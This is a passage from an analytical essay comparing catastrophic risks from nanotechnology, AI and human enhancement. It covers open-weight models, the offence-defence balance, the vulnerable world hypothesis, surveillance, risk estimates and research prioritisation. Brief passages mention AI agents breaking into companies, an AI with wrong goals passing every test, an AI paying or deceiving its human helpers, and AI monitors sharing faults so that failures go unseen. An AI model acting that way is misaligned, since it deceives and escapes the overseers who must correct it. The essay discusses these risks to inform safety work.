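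Bostrom also thought nanotechnology would be hard to regulate because, unlike nuclear weapons, it needs no rare isotopes or large, easily identified factories. This is mostly right for someone who obtains a copy of a small nanofactory. Many houses have enough electricity to run a one-kilogram factory at full speed, so the police would notice little. A national arsenal would be easier to spot because it would need a whole power station. The argument also applies much less well to people trying to invent the first factory, which would probably take years of specialised research.

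### Data centres and copied models

Training advanced AI is closer to building nuclear weapons than to Bostrom's picture of nanotechnology, because a leading developer needs many thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and as much electricity as a town. Governments could find and inspect the data centres used for training far more easily than a nanofactory in a garage.

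Training an AI model produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. A trillion weights stored at one byte each would take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Running a single copy requires only a few powerful computers. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall these "open-weight" models afterwards.

The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones and that the gap had been shrinking. If that continues, the need for large data centres will delay the spread of a dangerous ability by a year or less. Leaving harmful topics out of the training data seems to work better than some other protections, but the update still describes protections for open-weight models as immature. The *International AI Safety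 Report 2026* (2026) concludes that safeguards for these models have fundamental limits.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warns against treating this as evidence of safety. The lack of such misuse is some evidence that existing models are safe, but much weaker evidence about later ones, because a single published model that could guide a novice through starting a pandemic might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

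Nanofactories and AI models would both be hard to create but much easier to copy. Thousands of people could download a model on the same afternoon, whereas copying a factory would take raw materials, energy and at least a few hours, and each copy would be a physical object that somebody could seize.

### Can defence keep up with AI?

Military scholars use the term "offence-defence balance" for how much each side must invest to win (*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). In computer security, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do. For example, attackers choose whom to strike and when, and need only one success, while defenders design their own networks, can monitor them and outnumber the attackers. Lohn concludes that computer security is too varied for a single answer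 to whether AI will help attack or defence more.

Tests suggest that AI can help both attackers and defenders. DARPA, the US defence research agency, held a contest in which AI systems searched 54 million lines of code for flaws that the organisers had planted. According to the first update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one system found 77% of the flaws and repaired 61%. It left at least a fifth of the flaws it found unrepaired, and an attacker with the same system would know where they were. The update also notes that an attack usually takes several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to detect it.

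*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes contests in which AI agents attacked their opponents' systems while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if it kept the system running, there was no statistically significant difference between attack and defence. This counts against the idea that attackers must always win, but it does not prove that the sides were equal. A hospital that takes months to install updates is also in a much worse position than an AI agent that can repair its system during the contest.

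Defence looks harder in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one, in which case having the best AI would be little help to defenders. Bostrom gives an example from before modern AI, in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work. It is reasonable to expect AI to leave attack and defence fairly evenly matched in well-maintained software, but to favour attackers in biology until governments can produce and distribute treatments much faster.

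### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) classifies dangerous technologies more generally, comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. As an example, he imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but that is because of lucky physics, not careful policy.

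Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, governments cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, and nothing can reliably make governments cooperate when their security is at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation, Bostrom means a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

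A Type-1 vulnerability exists if mass destruction becomes too easy. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would want to cause it and could not be deterred. The threshold for "too easy" depends on how much damage each attack could do. Most cities would probably survive if a five-person team could build one crude nuclear bomb after a year's work, but civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions from a single release. AI that helped people design diseases could create this type of vulnerability, and so could unrestricted nanofactories. Cognitive enhancement could contribute only by making such inventions arrive sooner.

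In a Type-2a vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating. Nuclear deterrence became more stable in the 1960s because each superpower could expect some of its submarines to survive a surprise attack and retaliate. A technology that made striking first safe would remove this protection, and Bostrom names atomically precise manufacturing (APM) and AI as possible examples. An arms race with nanofactories and a race among developers to build superintelligence would both be of this type.

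A Type-2b vulnerability comes from many people each doing a little damage for a small reward, as in a much worse form of global warming. Bostrom guesses that half the world's population might take a harmful action that saved them less than 1% of their yearly income. The competition he feared among emulated minds is another example, since each mind would gain by giving up its "hobbies". Companies could create the same kind of problem if each handed a few more decisions to AI.

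Type-0 technologies have a hidden danger, so even careful and cooperative people would decide to use them. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to release 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Human enhancement would provide a slow example if nearly every parent chose the same heritable genetic edit before its harm appeared. AI would provide a faster one if a system passed every test its developers could think of and still had the wrong goals. A nanofactory accident is less likely to be Type-0, because engineers already know how to avoid free-living replicators.

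AI can therefore fit all four types, but a technology with one very likely route to disaster could still be more dangerous than one with four unlikely routes. The types are most useful for choosing a remedy, because keeping dangerous equipment from lone attackers does not slow a race between governments, and a treaty to slow that race would not reveal a hidden fault.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, he writes that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also worries that planning around extreme but very unlikely cases leads to bad policy. The lack of evidence for such a trend is a good reason to distrust claims that disaster is already close, but a weaker reason to dismiss technologies that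 nobody has built, since nuclear weapons did not appear in any data series before 1945.

### Surveillance, world government and tyranny

Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe: restricting technology, changing people's motives, preventing crimes before they happen and governing the world more effectively. He thinks halting all technological development would be nearly impossible, and disastrous if it succeeded, but he favours slowing the most dangerous research.

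Changing motives has limited value if many people are willing to attack. Suppose that 8,000 people are willing, and that the number needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that 8,000 is enough is about 98%, and halving the number of willing people lowers it only to about 90%. Bostrom similarly estimates that halving the number of such people would reduce this kind of risk by 5 or 10%. Moral enhancement would therefore have to change almost everyone who might attack to reduce the risk greatly.

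That leaves policing and global governance. To illustrate very effective policing, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while AI analyses the recordings and alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Domestic surveillance would not stop states from attacking each other, so some vulnerabilities would also require a world body strong enough to overrule national governments. Both the policing and the world body might have to exist before the danger appeared, because a dangerous discovery could spread within days.

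Bostrom admits that building such a surveillance system would mean building "turnkey totalitarianism", which a future ruler could switch on. He suggests requiring several independent groups to approve any use of the system, and hiding information that officials do not need. He leaves open whether surveillance and global governance would be desirable overall.

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a world government could be worse than the dangers it is meant to prevent. In a post on Econlib (2008), he puts at 5% the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand more. He had explained on Econlib (2005) that a totalitarian government has to expose its future leaders to the outside world or fall behind its competitors, and that this can weaken their loyalty to the system. A world government, having no rivals, would not face this dilemma.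 The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan case against world government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving to another country.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* points out that no regime has come close to making its rule permanent, but warns that AI and better surveillance might make this possible. Bostrom's surveillance tags would give a tyrant much of the power that past regimes lacked. They might also create new enemies of civilisation. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, argues that totalitarianism radicalises some of the people who come to want mass destruction. He would prefer to map possible technologies in advance and identify those that could destroy civilisation before anyone develops them. Tabarrok (2022), in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, goes further and argues that a global surveillance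 state might increase existential risk overall.

Bostrom's definition of devastation makes the trade look more attractive than it is. Humanity could recover from a disaster that killed 15% of people, terrible as it would be, but might never recover from a permanent tyranny. Anyone who accepts Parfit's reasons for treating permanent losses separately should therefore accept a higher chance of tyranny only if the chance of devastation falls by much more. Universal surveillance does not meet this standard on present evidence, although closer supervision of a few dangerous materials and laboratories might.

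### Is AI different in kind?

Nielsen thinks that superintelligent AI would make the general problem of dangerous technology more urgent, because it could speed up science, leading people to discover ways to cause mass destruction sooner, and could become a threat itself. He argues that the main issue is how much power such a system would confer, and that debates about whether people could control it miss this. A doomsday cult could do great damage with a perfectly obedient system.

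Enhanced people, emulated minds and AI systems could all act for themselves. They could look for a better weapon and plan how to use it, which a nanofactory cannot do. But genetic enhancement is slow, and brain emulation is a distant prospect. AI systems can already carry out plans, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face showed, and developers can run thousands of copies at once.

The main counterargument is that science depends on much more than intelligence. Researchers have to build equipment and observe the world, sometimes for years. If a project spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, AI that makes the thinking ten times faster makes the project only 1.8 times faster. Nielsen accepts that physical limits will remain, but he expects AI to remove many of today's bottlenecks, for example by using robots to gather data, and then to run into new ones.

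These limits would affect the other two technologies differently. AI could speed up the development of nanofactories by designing molecular machines and running experiments on them day and night. It would speed up genetic enhancement less, because it could improve the genetic predictors but could not make children grow up faster. These limits offer the least protection against attacks on software, which need almost no physical experiments.

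AI's dependence on people for chips, electricity and repairs is good protection against a system that tries to seize power alone, if people notice and agree to disconnect it. It is weaker protection against a system that pays or deceives its helpers. Developers also now use AI to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). If the supervising systems have the same faults as the ones they supervise, people could lose control while every safety report still looks normal.

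## How likely is each catastrophe, and how far can the estimates be trusted?

Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity run from zero to almost 100%. Estimates for nanotechnology are fewer and have fallen sharply since 2008. The best-known surveys have not covered human enhancement. Most of these numbers are personal opinions, so it matters who gave them and exactly what they were estimating.

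### The first rankings

In his 2002 ranking, Bostrom listed eleven possible causes of sudden extinction and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first. Nuclear war was second, followed by the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. Badly programmed superintelligence was fourth, an engineered disease fifth, grey goo sixth and asteroids tenth. He put grey goo well below deliberate misuse partly because engineers could design the machines to need a chemical not found in nature.

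Human enhancement is not on this list. Bostrom put takeover by one emulated mind and competition among many minds in separate lists, which cover disasters other than sudden extinction. He took both risks seriously but did not compare them with an attack using nanotechnology.

He gave only one figure, for all existential disasters together. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no deadline, so the figure is hard to compare with later ones.

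In July 2008 participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire about disasters that might happen before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
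| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

Respondents thought a natural pandemic would probably kill a million people, but gave it only a 0.05% chance of causing extinction. For AI, the median estimate was 5% both for a billion deaths and for extinction, which suggests that many respondents expected an AI disaster on that scale to kill everyone. One reason it might is that an AI system, unlike a virus, could search for survivors.

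The questionnaire listed no enhancement risk. Respondents could add other risks, and several named a totalitarian world government, a catastrophe to which enhancement might contribute. In their policy suggestions, some respondents wanted governments to avoid funding cognitive enhancement, nanotechnology and AI. Others wanted crash programmes, so that the technologies would be in the right hands and could help against other risks.

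Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. Leaving these out could change the median a lot. Suppose five of nine people answer a question with 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and the other four leave it blank. The median of the five answers is 5%, but if the blanks mean zero, the median of all nine is 1%.

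### Later estimates

*12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015), written for the Global Challenges Foundation, gives rough estimates of how likely each risk is to have an "infinite impact", meaning that civilisation collapses and never recovers, or that everyone dies. Aird's (2020) database of such estimates lists the report's figures for the next 100 years as 0.01% for nanotechnology and 0 to 10% for AI. Pamlin and Armstrong called their numbers placeholders, to be replaced when somebody had done better work.

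*The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, puts the total risk of an existential catastrophe by 2120 at one in six. Ord gave one in ten to AI with goals that conflict with ours, one in 30 to engineered pandemics, and one in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. He included nanotechnology in a leftover category of human-made dangers, which together got one in 50. As Aird notes, Ord meant these figures to show the right order of magnitude and warned readers not to treat them as precise or completely objective.

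*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the most elaborate exercise so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the roughly 170 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts, mostly from universities, research laboratories and think tanks. They answered 59 questions, first alone and then in groups, and typically spent dozens of hours doing so. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

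Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* recounts how experts and superforecasters failed to agree, despite hopes that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead to a shared answer. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert's final estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6%, and the median superforecaster's was 1%. Their estimates were proportionally closer for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, at 20% and 9%. For an AI-caused catastrophe of that size, the experts' median was 12% and the superforecasters' about 2%.

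Ordinary users of the forecasting website Metaculus fall between the two groups on extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports that their average estimate in March 2026 was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points. Well-known researchers' estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", are much further apart. Yann LeCun says 0%, Geoffrey Hinton about 50%, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy almost 100%.

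| Source | Date of estimate | Who answered | Question | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | 2002 | One philosopher | Existential disaster, no deadline | At least 25% |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Conference participants | Extinction before 2100 | Nanotechnology weapons 5%, AI 5%, any cause 19% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong | 2015 | Two main authors, after workshops and a literature review | Permanent collapse or extinction within 100 years | Nanotechnology 0.01%, AI 0 to 10% |
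| Ord | 2020 | One philosopher | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | AI 10%, engineered pandemics 3%, leftover human-made dangers 2%, any cause 17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 2022 | Experts and superforecasters | Extinction by 2100 | Any cause: experts 6%, superforecasters 1% |
| Metaculus | March 2026 | Users of the website | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Any cause 5%, about 3 points of it from AI |

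Engineered pandemics now rank above nanotechnology in estimates of catastrophic risk. In 2008, survey respondents rated nanotechnology weapons more than twice as likely as engineered pandemics to cause extinction. Ord later gave engineered pandemics a higher probability than nanotechnology and all the other dangers in his residual category combined. The institute lists AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics as subjects of its tournament, but not nanotechnology. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Challenges Annual Report 2018* has chapters on pandemics, biological warfare and solar geoengineering, but none on nanotechnology, which was one of the foundation's twelve risks three years earlier. The change in ranking makes sense because biologists can already alter viruses, while nobody can build a nanofactory.

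### Why did concern move from nanotechnology to AI?

Between 2008 and 2015, the published estimate of the risk from nanotechnology fell 500-fold, from 5% to 0.01%. No discovery made in those years could justify the drop. Different people had used a different method to answer a slightly different question, so the figures alone are a poor guide to what changed.

The AI estimates have the opposite problem, because they have changed little while AI has advanced a great deal. The median was 5% in 2008, when no AI system could hold a sensible conversation. A 2017 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Aird also lists, again produced 5%, but for an extremely bad long-run outcome such as extinction. Ord estimated 10% in 2020, and Metaculus users estimated about 3% in 2026, after AI agents had broken into real companies. The people who answered in 2008 may have already allowed for rapid progress,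 or they may have picked a number that sounded serious without being alarmist, in which case new evidence would not change it much.

There are still good reasons for the change of priorities. AI systems have gone from laboratory curiosities to doing part of their developers' research, while work on molecular factories has hardly begun. The argument that such factories can use fixed machinery also removed most of the fear of a grey goo accident.

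A rough check suggests that the 2008 estimate of a 5% chance of extinction from nanotechnology weapons by 2100 was too high. The 2022 forecast of arrival dates implies at most a 10 to 35% chance that the technology arrives by 2100, which is half the forecaster's probability that it is feasible at all. For the 2008 estimate to be right, the weapons would have to kill everyone in at least one in seven of the futures in which the technology arrives by then, and perhaps in one in two. Few of the arguments about arms races support a risk that high.

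Fashion probably played a part too. The estimates came from a small, close-knit group. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord all worked there, so a change of interests at one institute could alter most of the best-known estimates. Aird warns that many estimators had seen one another's figures or discussed them at length. Nanotechnology also had little support among mainstream scientists. Open Philanthropy has suggested that its early advocates wrote for the public before they had done much technical work and were dismissive of neighbouring fields, whose members then distanced themselves.

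Bostrom warned in 2002 of "good-story bias". People see many films in which heroes defeat robots or monsters, and hardly any in which humanity suddenly dies out, so they may find dramatic scenarios more believable than they should. Grey goo and a robot uprising both make good stories, so the bias does little to explain why one replaced the other, though it may have led people to overestimate both.

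Part of the shift is only a change of labels. Someone who expects a superintelligent system to invent nanotechnology weapons and kill everyone with them will probably count those deaths under AI now, but might have counted them under nanotechnology in 2002.

On balance, the evidence justifies putting AI first and moving nanotechnology down the lists, but not leaving it out. Nanotechnology still has a low chance of arriving before 2100, and AI could make it arrive sooner.

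### How the question changes the answer

The estimates in the table are probabilities of different events. Someone who worries mostly about permanent tyranny could give a high figure for existential catastrophe and a low one for extinction. Authors who quote the estimates often overlook this distinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites Ord's one in six as the chance of human extinction by 2100, but his estimate was for any existential catastrophe by 2120.

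One person's estimates can differ widely when they measure different things. *The Economics of p(doom)* puts the AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate at about 50%. Aird's database lists a 2019 estimate from him of about 10%, but that was for the share of the future's expected value that humanity would lose through one narrow kind of alignment failure. He added that he had made the number up and would give different ones if asked again.

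Some of the differences in time span are easy to correct. If the risk is the same every year, a total risk P over n years corresponds to a yearly risk of

a = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

The 2008 median of 19% covered 92 years, which is equivalent to 0.23% a year, or about 20.5% a century. Ord's 17% a century is equivalent to 0.19% a year. The two totals are close, though their breakdowns by cause are quite different. But the formula assumes the same risk every year, which suits asteroids much better than inventions. A nanofactory poses no direct danger until somebody builds it, and might pose a great deal in the following ten years.

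Other estimates assume that the technology will arrive. The researchers who gave 5% in 2017 were judging the effects of "high-level machine intelligence", so someone who sees only a 50% chance of such machines by 2100 would have to halve that figure to get the risk this century. The 2008 figure for AI is unconditional, so the 2017 figure needs this kind of adjustment before the two are compared.

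Breaking a scenario into steps can raise or lower the estimate. The argument that an AI system with the wrong goals could cause a catastrophe has four premises. Someone who gives each premise a probability of 80%, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets a total of 41%. Someone who gives each 50% gets 6%, and someone who gives each 20% gets 0.16%. Moderate disagreement about each step becomes a roughly 250-fold disagreement about the result. People can also underestimate the total by treating linked steps as independent. For example, a system capable enough to overcome human opposition would also be harder to correct.

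People usually give an event a higher total probability when someone lists the ways it could happen, a tendency psychologists call unpacking. The Oxford questionnaire listed eight ways for large numbers of people to die, so a question about extinction alone might well have produced an estimate below 19%.

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, also point out that multiplying two of a group's median estimates can give a result far from the median of its members' own conclusions. Suppose three people put the chance of superintelligence this century at 90%, 50% and 10%, and the chance that it would then cause extinction at 1%, 20% and 50%. Multiplying the medians gives 10%, but multiplying each person's two estimates gives 0.9%, 10% and 5%, with a median of 5%.

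### Who answers, and how carefully

People who attend a conference on global catastrophes probably worry about them more than other people do. Experts may choose to study a danger because they already think it large. Superforecasters have less of this bias but also less knowledge. A 2025 study by Field, cited in *The Economics of p(doom)*, found that experts disagree about AI partly because some have had much more exposure than others to the main ideas in AI safety. Learning the arguments may persuade people, or people who find them persuasive may go on to learn more.

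Experts in a neighbouring subject can be too dismissive of catastrophic risks. Beard and colleagues describe David Manheim's interviews with infectious disease specialists, who at first disputed that a natural disease could kill a billion people. Manheim asked them for a fundamental reason it was impossible, then what properties such a disease would need. After that, most gave useful estimates that agreed fairly well, and only one still thought it could not happen. None wanted to be quoted, because they feared for their reputations.

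Beard and colleagues reviewed 67 published claims about the likelihood of such disasters. They found that 45% of the sources, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on opinion, without direct reference to data, a model or a formal argument. Even estimates based on data and a clear model can disagree. Two analyses used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

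In their review, Beard and colleagues rate individual opinion very low for how it handles uncertainty, and ordinary surveys low. They particularly criticize the 2015 estimates for the Global Challenges Foundation for lacking a transparent method. They would prefer more use of the Delphi technique, in which a panel of experts answers the questions, reads an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answers again. Experts whose answers are at the extremes have to justify them. Beard and colleagues rate methods of this kind medium for uncertainty and above medium for rigour, but warn that participants may move towards the group just to avoid standing out.

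The 2022 tournament was closer to this ideal than anything before it. Disappointingly, the experts' figure for extinction was still six times as high as the superforecasters' after months of discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' answers on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so their records can't settle which group is right.

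Beard and colleagues note that superforecasters' accuracy had dropped significantly on questions more than 12 months ahead, so even a clear winner would have proved little about forecasts for 2100. Normal incentives also fail on extinction questions because nobody could collect a prize for a correct prediction, so Metaculus has to ask its users to answer in good faith.

Researchers should say how confident they are in their estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses separate terms for probability and confidence, so a reader can tell a well-supported 10% from a guess of 10%. Beard and colleagues think researchers on existential risk often avoid admitting doubt because it makes them look less credible. Until researchers report their confidence, the difference between 5% and 10% in the table is not worth arguing about. The difference between 10% for AI and 0.01% for nanotechnology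 is large enough to take more seriously, but the order is much more trustworthy than the size of the gap.

Human enhancement has no risk estimate because the questionnaires did not cover it, not because respondents thought the risk was zero. The slow pace of genetic change is a better reason than the missing estimate to rank enhancement below AI for this century. Enhancement still deserves attention because drugs could be used to keep a tyranny in power.

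### Is it worth speculating at all?

Some critics think that better estimates would not address the main problem. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) complains that writers on nanotechnology and human enhancement begin with "if" and then behave as though they had said "when". A sentence might begin by saying that molecular manufacturing might be possible within 20 to 50 years and end by demanding that we prepare for an age of global abundance, by which point the reader has forgotten that the first half was a guess. In Nordmann's most extreme example, supporters of life extension move from "if we could stop ageing, refusing to do so might be like murder" to accusing anyone who doubts the research of being complicit in murder now.

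Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, does not object to discussing enhancements that already exist. Glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra all raise ethical or political questions, but they improve how an ordinary body works for a while without changing its limits. He denies that they are the first steps towards a new kind of human being. He also thinks that enthusiasts keep confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can actually build.

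Nordmann's practical worry is that ethical concern is limited. As the physicist Richard Jones explains in *Against nanoethics*, on Soft Machines, time spent worrying about something that may never happen cannot be spent on developments already under way. Nordmann's example of a real problem is the toxicity of nanoparticles, which had started a useful debate about how to govern risks. He accepts some warnings about the future. When people hear that global warming will flood the Netherlands, for example, they ask whether the trend is real and what they can do about it, which directs their attention to the present.

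The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, speculation, and values* (2008) that a rule against speculative cases would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important work in ethics. It can make sense to prepare for a very unlikely outcome if it would be bad enough. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths.

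That calculation needs a probability, and Nordmann could fairly object that anyone can make one up. Inventing a danger and giving it a one-in-1,000 chance does not show that it deserves more attention than nanoparticles. Roache's argument is strongest when there is independent evidence that the "if" is becoming more likely and waiting for certainty would leave too little time to act.

Nanotechnology and AI have turned out differently in the nearly 20 years since Nordmann wrote. Nobody needs a plan for the abundance that nanofactories might bring. But Nordmann's examples also included the idea that governments will have to change criminal law to hold machines responsible as they act more independently, and California is now suing OpenAI over what its agents did. Because the defendant is a company, the law has not had to change in the way the speculation assumed, but lawyers would have been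 wrong to dismiss the whole subject in 2007. Nordmann's objection applies to only some of the claims about enhancement. Companies already sell embryo scores that claim to predict intelligence, while a war between human species is still very remote speculation.

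## How should research effort be divided among the three?

Most recent estimates put the risk from AI far above the risk from nanotechnology, but an extra researcher can sometimes do more good by working on a smaller risk, because one person adds much more to a field of two than to a field of thousands. Funders therefore try to estimate the value of additional work, which depends on both the size of the problem and how much work people already do on it.

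### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

The usual method multiplies three numbers:

value of one more worker = importance × tractability × neglectedness

Importance is the good done by solving 1% of the problem. Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved by increasing the work on it by 1%. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more worker increases the work. A field of 50 people grows by 2% when somebody joins and a field of 5,000 grows by 0.02%, so the smaller field is 100 times as neglected. Multiplying the three numbers cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra worker.

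The Effective Altruism Forum's article *ITN framework* credits Holden Karnofsky with developing the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. In late 2014, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the numerical version that the careers adviser 80,000 Hours uses.

The formula is true by definition, so it says nothing about the world until someone adds a view of how returns change as a field grows. Cotton-Barratt derives one from ignorance. Suppose that a problem will be solved once the total work on it reaches a certain amount, but nobody knows that amount even to the nearest factor of ten. He spreads the probability evenly over the possible orders of magnitude, so the chance of success by the time people have done z units of work is

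P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where x is the smallest amount that could plausibly be enough and y is the largest. If x is one worker-year and y is 10,000, each doubling of the total has about a 7.5% chance of solving the problem. Going from 10 to 20 worker-years is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, although the second step costs 100 times as much. These are called logarithmic returns. The value of the next worker-year is inversely proportional to the work already done, which gives a simple rule for comparing risks:

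risk removed by the next worker ≈ k × risk / existing effort

Here k stands for tractability. If two problems are equally tractable, a funder can rank them by dividing each risk by the number of people working on it.

Some evidence suggests that whole fields behave like this. Cotton-Barratt cites Nicholas Rescher's finding that scientists made first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while the resources for science grew exponentially, and notes that approvals of new drugs in the United States followed a similar pattern. But a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler found logarithmic returns only in mature fields. In young fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew with the square root of the total number of contributors, so returns declined much more slowly. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting first-rate contributors is a good measure of progress. If the finding is right, though, it applies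 to nanotechnology strategy, where hardly anyone works.

The rule also fails when people know something about the cost of a solution. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine for it, but doubling the first $1 million would have achieved almost nothing, because developing a vaccine and getting it to billions of people costs vastly more. Some jobs have no diminishing returns. Clearing a heap of rubbish takes about the same work per tonne throughout, so it doesn't matter how many people have already helped. Other problems have no solution, so k is zero.

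### A worked example

All the figures in this table are invented, though the figure for nanotechnology's arrival is close to the 2022 forecast of 1 to 2% without transformative AI.

| | Nanotechnology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by 2040 | 1.5% | 50% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | 10% | 10% |
| Risk by 2040 | 0.15% | 5% |
| People working to reduce the risk | 2 | 2,000 |
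| Risk for each person at work | 0.075% | 0.0025% |

AI carries about 33 times as much risk as nanotechnology, but 1,000 times as many people work on it. If returns are logarithmic and the two fields are equally tractable, a little extra work on nanotechnology therefore removes about 30 times as much risk as the same work on AI. A whole extra worker on nanotechnology removes only about 24 times as much as one on AI, because one person is a large addition to a team of two. If doubling either field would remove a tenth of its risk, the new nanotechnology worker would have about a one in 11,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and the new AI worker about a one in 280,000 chance.

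Each person who moves from AI to nanotechnology makes nanotechnology less neglected, so the advantage of moving shrinks and doesn't justify moving the whole AI field. The advantage disappears once the number of people in each field is proportional to its risk. In the example, about 58 of the 2,002 people would then work on nanotechnology and the rest on AI.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how secure the result is:

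| Change to the example | Where a little extra work removes more risk |
|---|---|
| AI is certain to arrive by 2040 | Nanotechnology, by 15 times |
| AI is certain to arrive and to cause a catastrophe | Nanotechnology, by 1.5 times |
| Nanotechnology has a 0.15% chance of arriving | Nanotechnology, by 3 times |
| Nanotechnology has a 0.05% chance of arriving | Neither |
| Work on nanotechnology is 10 times less tractable | Nanotechnology, by 3 times |
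| Work on nanotechnology is 100 times less tractable | AI, by about 3 times |
| Another 100 people already do work that reduces the nanotechnology risk | AI, by 1.7 times |

Under the model, with the other inputs unchanged, the next worker should go to nanotechnology even if AI were certain to cause a catastrophe by 2040. This is hard to believe, and it shows how much the answer depends on the claim that only two people are working on nanotechnology risk. Arms-control experts and chemical regulators who have never heard of nanofactories might still do a lot to contain them. Counting about 60 such people would remove nanotechnology's advantage in the example.

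The shape of the returns matters as much. A more general rule divides the risk by effort^η, where η measures how fast returns diminish. It is 1 for logarithmic returns, 0.5 for square-root returns and 0 for constant returns. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to its own grants as logarithmic by default, but used η = 0.375 in 2021 to model returns to GiveWell's. If the two problems are otherwise equally hard, AI comes out ahead when η is below about 0.51. Square-root returns make the two almost exactly equal, and η = 0.375 puts AI ahead by about 2.5 times. Nobody has the data to choose between 0.4 and 1 for a field of two people, so the thirtyfold advantage is not persuasive on its own.

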